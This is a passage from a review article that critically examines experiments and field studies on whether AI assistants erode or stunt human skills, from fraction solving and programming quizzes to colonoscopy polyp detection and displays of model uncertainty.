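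Each check adds 1 to the strength of the rule in memory. Reading the explanation without checking adds a smaller amount, ε, to account for the earlier objection that people learn from reading. If someone practises on 24 claims and checks 16% of them, the practice adds about 6 when ε is 0.1 and about 22 when ε is 0.9, ignoring forgetting. Someone who checks every claim gains 24. So if reading teaches nearly as much as checking, the rule ends up almost as strong when someone else does the checking.

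Trattner simulated a test 90 days after practice, using 1,000 sets of assumptions about how people learn and forget. The gains are median differences compared with simulated people who practiced on tasks whose answers they could copy from an assistant that was always right and was described as always right.

| Practice | Claims checked | Gain in later unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copyable task, assistant always right and said to be | 16% | – |
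| Copyable task, assistant said to err but never errs | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Copyable task, assistant errs and is said to | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Check-requiring task | 100% | 5.8 points |

The order of these results follows from the assumptions, and their size depends on numbers that nobody has measured. They are useful because they make the theory testable. Its most distinctive prediction is that telling people an assistant makes mistakes will help them learn from tasks where they can copy the answer, but will make no difference when the task already requires a check. On a rival account, doubt also makes people check more thoroughly, so a warning would help a little even when a check is required. Trattner estimates that ruling out a difference of two percentage points would take about 530 people per group.

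The theory also applies only when a correct explanation from an independent source follows every claim, and few users of an assistant get one. It predicts whether people retain a rule they have practised, but it does not explain how they recognize which rule applies to an unfamiliar claim. It also does not cover what happens to skills people already had, so it is relevant to skills that never form but does not resolve the pilots' problem.

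### People still forming a skill

Fan's framework separates the stock, people whose ability in a subject is largely formed, from people in formation, who are still acquiring it. The same person can belong to both groups. For example, an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar code library is in formation for that library.

In this framework, K₀ is what a person can do unaided before a period of using AI, K₁ is what they can do unaided afterwards, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀ is the change. Researchers should measure K₁ after a delay and on new problems. Y is a separate measure of the quality of the work people produce with AI. A negative ΔK can be a sign that someone who already had a skill has lost some of it. For someone still learning, ΔK may be positive but too small, as with the programming class that gained 15 points when another gained 25.

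Fan argues that the largest sources of data can't settle whether AI erodes skills. Records of how people use assistants cover millions of conversations, but they come mostly from skilled workers and show what people produce, not how their skills change. Experiments measure changes in skill, mostly in students and novices, but each includes at most about a thousand people, and they have found both losses and gains. Fan says that nobody is measuring whether AI has eroded skills across the population, and she does not claim that it has.

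The distinction also affects what kind of help would preserve a skill. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) suggests that novices may benefit when a system withholds its suggestion until they have reasoned for themselves, while experts who can already judge the suggestion may find the delay tedious. A system that treats the two differently has to assess each user's competence, which takes away some of a professional's control over their own development.

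## What people can do once the assistant is removed

Researchers can study whether an assistant leaves people less able by letting them use one, then taking it away and testing them. The result depends on the comparison group, the delay before the test and the task. Most experiments so far have asked people to solve problems rather than check solutions.

### Fractions and reading comprehension

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people were given 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning for the last three. The control group had no AI for any of the problems. People in both groups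 could skip any problem, and they saw the correct solution after a wrong answer.

In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems alone. The control group also had a sidebar, with worked examples, which disappeared before the test as the assistant did. The third experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, a US college admissions test. Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and the test began as soon as the assistant was gone.

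| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions (307 people analysed) | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | No AI | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| 2, fractions (585) | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3, reading (168) | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

People who had used AI solved fewer of the test problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although in the second experiment the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

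The first experiment exaggerates the gap in solve rates between the two groups. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with GPT-5 could reach three by copying. This exclusion and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 41 of the 163 in the control group, so more of the weakest people remained in the AI group. Liu and colleagues point out this flaw, and in the second experiment they excluded people by their scores on the three easy problems instead. The two groups then lost similar shares, and the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. Each person had three test problems, so a 6-point gap is about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people.

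The smaller gap seems to be real. When Liu and colleagues counted only the people who had solved all three easy problems, those who had used AI solved 78% of the test problems and the others solved 85%.

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved in the test | Skipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
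| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | – |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and those who asked for answers did worse. People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless. The 37 who ignored the assistant practised alone, as the control group did, yet solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, although the three easy problems had not revealed any reliable difference between the groups. People who asked for hints may likewise have differed from people who asked for answers, and Liu and colleagues caution that this comparison is not necessarily causal.

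### Whether people couldn't solve the problems or didn't try

Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as unsolved, so each gap in solve rates is the sum of extra skips and extra wrong answers. In the first experiment, the 16-point gap consists of 9 points of skips and 7 of wrong answers. The split is 3 and 3 in the second experiment, and 7 and 6 in the third. About half of each gap comes from problems people skipped, and nobody knows how many of those they could have solved.

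Participants had little reason to try, because the instructions told them that everyone would be paid the same however they did. Liu and colleagues regard skipping as a measure of motivation independent of ability, because a wrong guess carried no penalty. But people also skip problems they find hard, and a problem is harder for someone who has not just practised similar ones. Some wrong answers may also reflect carelessness, so neither column of the table isolates ability or effort.

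The control group had practised more, which could explain part of the gap even if nobody lost any skill. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been a practice problem in both fraction experiments. People in the control group had either solved it or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while people with GPT-5 could have copied the answer without reading the problem.

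Participants who asked for answers scored 10 percentage points lower on the test than on the three easy problems at the start, while the control group scored about the same on both. But the easy problems had one step each, and two of the three test problems had more. The control group's practice may have made up for the extra difficulty.

Adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so withheld effort and missed practice seem much more plausible explanations than skill loss. Researchers could distinguish effort from practice by paying half of the participants for each correct answer in the test. If the gap disappeared among the paid participants, withheld effort would explain most of it.

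Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Working alone may feel slow after an assistant has solved several problems in seconds, and people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either idea. In the paper's public summary, they describe a "heavy cognitive cost" and warn that the effects might build up with daily use. But in the limitations section, they acknowledge that the experiments covered only brief use, that nobody knows whether the effects last for hours or days, and that an assistant which held back answers might not cause them.

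### Judging whether news is real

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how well people evaluate claims. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. The 67 people in the analysis completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

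The chatbot searched the web and tried to persuade anyone who was wrong. It was unusually reliable because Rani and colleagues had removed the six of 55 items it misclassified. When people's first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the conversation compared with before it | +21.3 |
| New items at the end of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |
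| Items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 |

The abstract gives the first two figures as 21% and 15.3%, but the results section shows they are percentage points. If accuracy had started at 70%, a fall of 15.3 points would leave it at about 55%, compared with about 59% after a fall of 15.3 percent.

The fall of 15.3 points is the finding that suggests harm, but it comes from tests people took just after talking to the chatbot, at the end of a 40-minute session. They may have been tired or bored, and more so the third time. The items at the start of each later session are a better test of lasting ability, because people judged them about two weeks after last using the chatbot. On those items the fall was 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7, so it could be due to chance.

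Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions. That is possible, but the declines on the two tests differ by only 8.5 points, about 1.4 times the standard error of that difference if the two estimates are independent. The data are consistent with either a temporary effect of using the chatbot or a modest decline on both tests.

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the chatbot caused either decline, because they had no comparison group that judged the same news for a month without it. They also spread the 49 remaining items across the three sessions, so the later items may have been harder. And 28 of the 105 participants dropped out, which could have changed the results in either direction.

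Over the month, people's accuracy at the end of the sessions fell by about 26 points on fake items. It fell by about 3 points on real items, which could easily be due to chance. If people had only become more likely to call items real, their accuracy on real items should have risen, unless it was already near its maximum. So people seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, not just more inclined to answer "real".

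The evidence that people learned little is stronger than the evidence that they got worse. At the start of the sessions, the upper end of the confidence interval is a gain of less than two points, although harder items could have hidden some improvement. Yet 18 of the 67 participants began sceptical of the chatbot and later said it had taught them to recognize false information. Rani and colleagues don't report those people's accuracy separately, but nothing in the overall results suggests that many of them were right.

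### Learning a new programming library

Programmers check code as part of their work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well they do this after learning with an assistant. Shen and Tamkin ran the experiment through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells such assistants. The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with it. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

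Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors in code, work out what a piece of code does, and explain the ideas behind the library. The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67% (InfoQ, 2026). Shen and Tamkin also report the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. The estimate is 0.74 standard deviations, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. People with AI finished slightly sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

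The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because of the errors people ran into while working. The typical participant without AI ran into three, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to understand it better to continue. Both groups had read a fair amount of code, which may be why they differed least on those questions. Shen and Tamkin did not preregister this breakdown by question type, so it needs confirmation.

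They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Pattern of use | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
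| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had worked without AI. Shen and Tamkin conclude that these ways of using an assistant preserve learning. They may be right, but the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, as they did in the second fraction experiment. Developers who grasp a new library quickly may be more likely to ask about its concepts, while those who are lost may be more likely to ask the assistant to fix their code. The recordings suggest that mental effort mattered more than typing, because people who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than people who pasted it.

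Nobody in Shen and Tamkin's experiment knew the Trio library beforehand, so they measured a failure to form a skill, not the "erosion" of skills they write of. The participants also had little reason to learn it. They received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as they could, and some of those with AI said afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention. A developer who needed the library for a job might use the same assistant differently. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would have lasted.

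### Mathematics lessons and chess clubs

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a field experiment with about 1,000 high school students learning mathematics. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, others used a version designed as a tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had neither. On an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% below the control group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group.

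Bastani and colleagues assigned each student a version, so their study is better evidence about hints than the comparison in the fraction experiment. The tutor's main benefit was that it avoided most of the harm. Students who practised with it did not end up clearly ahead of those who practised without AI.

In a later study, Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani followed more than 200 chess club members through three months of training. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, all of them received automatic tips at important moments in their games, and one group could also ask for help at any time, including the best next move. By the end, students in that group were asking for a move every three or four turns. Their performance had improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who got only the automatic tips, and a difference remained when the researchers tested both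 groups again weeks later.

Both strong and weak players asked for too much help. Many students knew this was a mistake, and one remarked that the help option wouldn't help him win against human opponents. Knowing that help can hinder learning evidently wasn't enough to make them use less of it. Students who played for enjoyment asked for somewhat less.

Both groups gained skill. Everyone had the automatic tips, so the experiment didn't compare AI with no AI. Glessmer (2026), in her notes on the paper, adds that both groups learned more than students who had no access to the platform. Those students were not part of the study and may have been less keen or trained less, so this is weak evidence that the platform helped. Still, the comparison makes it hard to cite the chess study as proof that AI assistance leaves people worse off than having none. The study is clearer evidence that people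 learn less when they can get the answer whenever they want it.

Unlike the experiments on fractions and programming, the chess study included a follow-up after several weeks. Dolan (2026) describes another experiment with a delayed test, in which students who had used ChatGPT to study new material tended to remember less of it weeks later. The test measured memory, which is only part of what a person needs to judge an explanation.

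### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

Students can also learn more with AI than without it. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which a purpose-built AI tutor outperformed in-class active learning in a university physics course. It also cites Pardos and Bhandari's finding that ChatGPT's hints produced learning gains comparable to those from hints written by people.

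These results are consistent with the findings on school mathematics, because an assistant can substitute well for a teacher but still be a poor substitute for practice. Kestin and colleagues compared a carefully designed tutor with a class, and Pardos and Bhandari compared two sources of hints. Bastani and colleagues, however, compared a chatbot that gave answers with practice that students did themselves.

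On-demand help can benefit some students. In one of the two experiments in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), 266 physics students could choose when to get feedback from an AI. Having this choice raised high achievers' performance by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average student in that group to about the 65th percentile. Low achievers' autonomy fell by about the same amount on the study's own measure. The high achievers may have gained from having control because feedback usually responds to something a student has already tried, whereas the chess students could ask for a move before they had thought of one. However, the two studies differ in many other ways.

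*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK schools in which LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, helped students with mathematics. Human tutors read every message before a student saw it and approved the vast majority without changes. The paper reports immediate success but leaves longer-term effects to later research. Because tutors reviewed the messages, the trial provides little evidence about students who use an assistant alone.

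Another, much longer trial ended with an exam taken without AI. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, where all the students had an AI tutor. For half of them, an algorithm also chose the next problem based on their performance and their conversations with the tutor. The other half followed a fixed order from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. AEI, a US think tank, adds that students wrote the exam by hand, with no devices, and that beginners gained most. The gain came almost entirely from students spending more time on the problems and making more attempts, not from harder problems. Because both groups had the tutor, the trial can't show whether the tutor helped, but it does show that students with an AI tutor can be led to do more of the work themselves.

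Liu and colleagues describe earlier evidence of harm as mostly correlational or based on small samples. They count Shen and Tamkin's experiment and *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a much-publicized study of essay writing, among the small-sample studies. Their own experiments are large and randomized, but larger samples can't show whether an effect of 15 minutes' use will grow, fade or stay the same over a year.

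### Solving, checking and explaining

The experiments differ most in what people had to do alone.

| Experiment | Compared with | Time of the unaided test | Task in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | People without AI | Immediately | Solving fractions, answering questions about short texts |
| Rani and colleagues | The same people, weeks earlier | Immediately, and after two weeks | Judging whether news is real |
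| Shen and Tamkin | People without AI | Immediately | Finding errors, reading code, answering questions about concepts |
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Students without AI | After practice with the chatbot | Solving mathematics problems |
| Chess study | Students with automatic tips only | After training, and again weeks later | Playing chess |

Studies of problem solving find fairly consistently that people who could get answers from an assistant did worse alone than people who had worked the problems out themselves or had got less help. In the chess study, the difference lasted for weeks. In most cases, the people who did worse had practised less and so learned less. None of the experiments establishes that people lost a skill they already had.

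Only two of the experiments directly tested people's ability to check. Rani and colleagues measured over a month whether people could tell true from false, but had no comparison group. Shen and Tamkin had a good comparison group, but tested people only once, on a programming library they had known for less than an hour. Their result is the best evidence so far that relying on an assistant can leave people less able to find errors, though it concerns people who are still learning, and errors in code rather than in the reasons an assistant gives.

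The reading questions in Liu and colleagues' third experiment are a borderline test of the ability to check. In one question, the first text says that self-healing concrete could make bridges last longer, and the second says that the healing seems to depend on slow reactions with seawater. The correct answer was that the first text is too optimistic. To choose it, people had to understand an objection, but they didn't have to find it themselves because the second text states it.

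Tests of whether people can solve problems don't measure whether they can check solutions. Suppose an assistant calculates (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 by adding the tops and the bottoms of the first two fractions, which gives 3/7 and a final answer of 9/35. Someone who has forgotten about common denominators couldn't get the right answer, 11/20, but they might still notice that 3/7 is less than 2/3, and that adding a quarter to a number can't make it smaller. An experiment could have people practise with or without an assistant, then judge a mixture of right and wrong solutions, and calculate d′ for each group.

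Even less research has tested whether people can explain an answer unaided. Shen and Tamkin's questions about concepts come closest, but none of these experiments asked people to reconstruct an assistant's explanation without looking at it, or to say what was wrong with a faulty one. Someone who rejects 9/35 because it looks too small has checked the answer correctly, but may still be unable to say why the fractions need a common denominator.

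## Skilled people working without AI after using it

The best evidence on whether an established skill declines after people use AI comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The software described earlier marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall) but gives no explanation, so these studies apply to judging explanations only by analogy. But they follow working professionals who had learned the skill long before, whereas most participants in the experiments above used an assistant for less than an hour or were still learning. Two of the studies seem to conflict.

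### Polyp detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 with 648 done without AI in the three months after. During those later months, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the day. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

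The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

Three months of part-time help is unlikely to make an experienced doctor forget what an adenoma looks like, although the title calls the result deskilling. The endoscopists still did almost half of the later procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off, which would be a drop in effort rather than a loss of skill. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while AI was running. If that habit carried over to days without AI, doctors would miss growths they could still recognize.

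Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, propose "skill reallocation" instead. Doctors may watch less closely for polyps and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study didn't measure whether doctors got better at anything else.

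The patients may also have changed. On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, less than before they had any AI, though the difference could be due to chance. If it wasn't chance, either they searched less carefully even with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. But the researchers couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. They also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't tell whether busier endoscopists had hurried.

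The rate fell at all four centres. Based on the published counts, it fell by 12 points at the centre that started with the highest rate and by less than one point at the centre that started with the lowest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

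### Why a Norwegian study found no lasting change

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

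| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the less experienced group's improvement while they had AI. The group's higher rate in the last phase mostly reflects who did the procedures, rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven members, all with below-average rates, did only 56 of the 476 procedures in that phase. If everyone had kept their original rate, the group's rate would have been 35.8%.

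The experienced group is the better comparison with Poland. The confidence interval for Norway in the next table comes from a simple calculation with the published counts.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Procedures without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counted as a find | Adenoma of any size, or cancer | Polyp of at least 5 mm |
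| AI during the later period | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| Change in percentage points | −6.0 | −1.1 |
| 95% confidence interval | −10.5 to −1.6 | −4.9 to 2.7 |

The two intervals overlap, and the 4.9-point gap between the estimates is only about 1.6 times its standard error. A true decline of three points, for example, would be consistent with both studies. So the studies may not conflict, although differences in design could also explain the gap.

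The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths, which may be the ones doctors come to leave to the AI. In the 685-patient colonoscopy trial that Sánchez reviews, the AI helped mainly with adenomas smaller than 10 mm, and the largest share of the benefit came from those of 5 mm or less. The Polish results fit this explanation, because the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. However, that estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a change of about half in either direction. The Norwegian endoscopists also estimated polyp size by eye, so a doctor who began to call 4 mm polyps 5 mm would have appeared to find more.

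Pedersen and colleagues stress that the Norwegian endoscopists no longer had AI in the last phase, while the Polish ones still used it on other days. They suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. This would make sense if doctors search less hard because they are used to having help. The experienced group's procedures in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after those in the AI phase, which left time for the habit of searching harder to return.

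The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on the AI very little. It didn't help them find more polyps, they had to switch it on themselves, and some endoscopists in the study found its sound disturbing. Losing the AI would have little effect on doctors who had ignored it, so the Norwegian study is a weak test of what happens to experienced doctors who do rely on AI.

Differences between patients are a smaller problem in Norway, where the researchers knew the reason for nearly every procedure and left out patients who came from the national screening programme. Still, the share of the experienced group's patients who were having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4% in the first phase to 8.0% in the last. These patients have polyps much more often than others, so the change would have lowered the detection rate slightly.

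The Norwegian result can't rule out a small decline. Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a change of five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 26%, they would have needed about 7,700 procedures in each phase. A two-point fall would matter if it affected every clinic in a country. With only six experienced endoscopists, the average also depends heavily on who took part. One endoscopist's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, although the 27.7% comes from only 47 procedures.

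### Programmers' practice records

Programming is closer to checking an explanation, because programmers have to reason about why code works. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao had no record of whether these people used AI, so inferred it from their practice submissions, assuming that people who use AI solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and retry less often within half an hour of a failure.

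After ChatGPT's release, the more closely users' practice fitted this pattern, the less their contest ratings rose. Users whose fit was one standard deviation closer gained about 18 points less, when the average gain was 300. Yao calls this "erosion" but defines the word as slower growth, not the loss of existing skill. The estimate excludes finalists in two elite contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Among those finalists, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

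Yao also grouped users by when they entered their first rated contest, which is more relevant to skills people already had. Among non-finalists, each unit of the pattern score went with a gain 23 points smaller for those who started after mid-2021, 11 points smaller for those who started between 2019 and mid-2021, and 4 points smaller for those who started between 2015 and 2018. The 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. Programmers who learned before AI may have kept their skills, but they may also have used AI less, since Yao found that established users didn't change how they practised when ChatGPT came out.

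The pattern may not mainly reflect AI use. The gap in first-attempt success between people who started before 2019 and those who started after mid-2021 was largest on some of the harder problems and absent on the easiest, where AI should have helped most. Yao acknowledges that a gradual change in how people practise could explain the shift just as well as AI. The ratings are also a poor measure of unaided skill, because people could use AI in the online contests.

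In one of the elite contests, where contestants could not use AI, the result was in the opposite direction. Among 67 finalists who had started after mid-2021, those whose practice had moved further towards the pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems, though the difference could be due to chance. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds had already removed people who let AI do their practice for them. The data fit that explanation, but they don't show how any of these people used AI.

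### Interviews with junior developers

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, asked 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil how they used AI at work. Most said they learned less deeply from it than from documentation, forums and their own mistakes. One said that what he learned from AI was "much more forgettable" than what he learned by getting something wrong and looking it up. Another said of working with AI, "I could probably send a rocket to NASA. But without it, no."

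Most said they decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. They gave it routine code and kept decisions about architecture or the client's business rules for themselves. But one developer let AI write a rule he didn't understand for a financial project. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to undo some operations.

The developers' rule is sensible, but following it requires the ability that relying on AI may erode. Bastos and Ribeiro point out that people used to learn to judge code by writing it, and junior developers now hand over part of that work to AI. Senior colleagues may also find it harder to notice what a junior doesn't know. In 12 of the 13 interviews, participants said they no longer asked senior staff basic questions about code, because the AI answered them.

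Bastos and Ribeiro didn't test the developers' skills, so the interviews can't show whether anyone's ability had changed. Nearly all the participants said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that it had happened to them. They may have been right about themselves, since people who worry about dependence may take more care. These developers were also still learning, so even if their accounts of shallow learning were accurate, they would be evidence of a skill that hadn't formed, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, rather than one that had eroded.

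### From detecting to reasoning, and from months to years

Finding a polyp takes sustained attention and a trained eye, while checking an explanation takes remembering relevant facts, following an argument and noticing what it leaves out. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully could start again the next day, but a pharmacist who has forgotten which drugs depend on CYP3A4 would have to relearn them. The Polish result therefore doesn't show that reasoning declines, or the Norwegian one that it recovers. The studies of physicians who followed faulty advice don't show either change, because they tested people while they had the AI.

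Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues that tested skilled professionals' reasoning after they had used AI. Practising patent lawyers drafted documents with AI and later did a task without it. The senior lawyers who had used AI did better on that task than the control group. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor. Experienced people may therefore learn from AI, at least over three months, although drafting is a different skill from finding faults in someone else's reasoning.

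Multi-year evidence is harder to interpret because people's skills change over that time anyway. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which endoscopists' detection rates without AI did not fall after their clinic introduced it. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The study can't show how much they would have improved if the clinic had never had AI.

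Most of the long-term evidence that thinking skills decline comes from older kinds of automation. Besides the airline pilots, Yao cites a study of an accounting firm by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who found that relying on automated software had eroded accountants' expertise in tasks they were still responsible for. An assistant that gives reasons might preserve more expertise than such software if people read the reasons critically, or less if it takes over more of the thinking. ChatGPT has been available only since November 2022, and none of these studies tested professionals' ability to find faults in explanations before and after years of using an assistant.

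## Answers designed to keep users able to check

Such long-term studies don't exist yet, but developers still have to decide how an assistant should answer. It can say when it is unsure, to help readers see which answers need checking, and link its claims to evidence, to make checking faster. It can also ask for the reader's own answer first, or give a hint instead of a solution, so that the reader practises the reasoning that checking requires.

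### Saying how sure the model is

Stated uncertainty can help readers decide which answers to check, provided that the model expresses it more often when it is wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, and warned that people would over-rely on wrong answers as a result. Wording also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal phrase "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

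Villavicencio and colleagues asked how detailed uncertainty information should be. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each, and a fourth saw red shading on the most uncertain words. Everyone could open links or search the web. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the acceptance rates.

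| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 1.0 | −0.7 |

None of the versions made people measurably more accurate. Shading the words made people more willing to accept any answer, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. But the shading shows the model's confidence in its next word, which can differ from its confidence in a fact. A model might give "juice" and "drink" similar probabilities in a sentence that is true either way, then give the name of the wrong enzyme a high probability.

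People who saw the diagram searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty information. But they searched about twice as often when the answer was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), while the other group's searching did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. The diagram may therefore have helped people choose which answers to check, although they ended up no more accurate.

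Better estimates might have produced better results, as informative ones did for Steyvers and colleagues. Villavicencio and colleagues kept the model's own estimates, which are often too high even for wrong answers, because they wanted to test what current methods provide.

### Accepting fewer errors without getting better at finding them

Some designs reduce over-reliance mainly by making people less willing to rely on the assistant at all. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three such designs on 400 people. Each person answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose good and bad advice at random.

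A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the uncertain words highlighted. The fourth saw an "implicit answer", which argued for an option without naming it or left out the last step of a calculation.

On the LSAT questions, highlighting and implicit answers both made people better at resisting wrong advice. People also seemed to take less of the right advice, but that decrease was not statistically significant. Implicit answers took significantly longer to use. In the jar task, none of the three designs helped people rely on the advice more appropriately.

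Bo and colleagues distinguish relying on advice too often or too rarely from failing to recognize which advice is worth following. These correspond roughly to response bias and discrimination. An intervention that makes people suspicious of all advice, like the hypothetical warning label described earlier, changes only how often they rely on it.

Their summary measure does not fully separate the two either. It divides the share of right advice that people adopt by the share of wrong advice that they adopt, so higher is better. Take the three users from the earlier example, who all have a d′ of about 1:

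| User | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts readily | 84% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |
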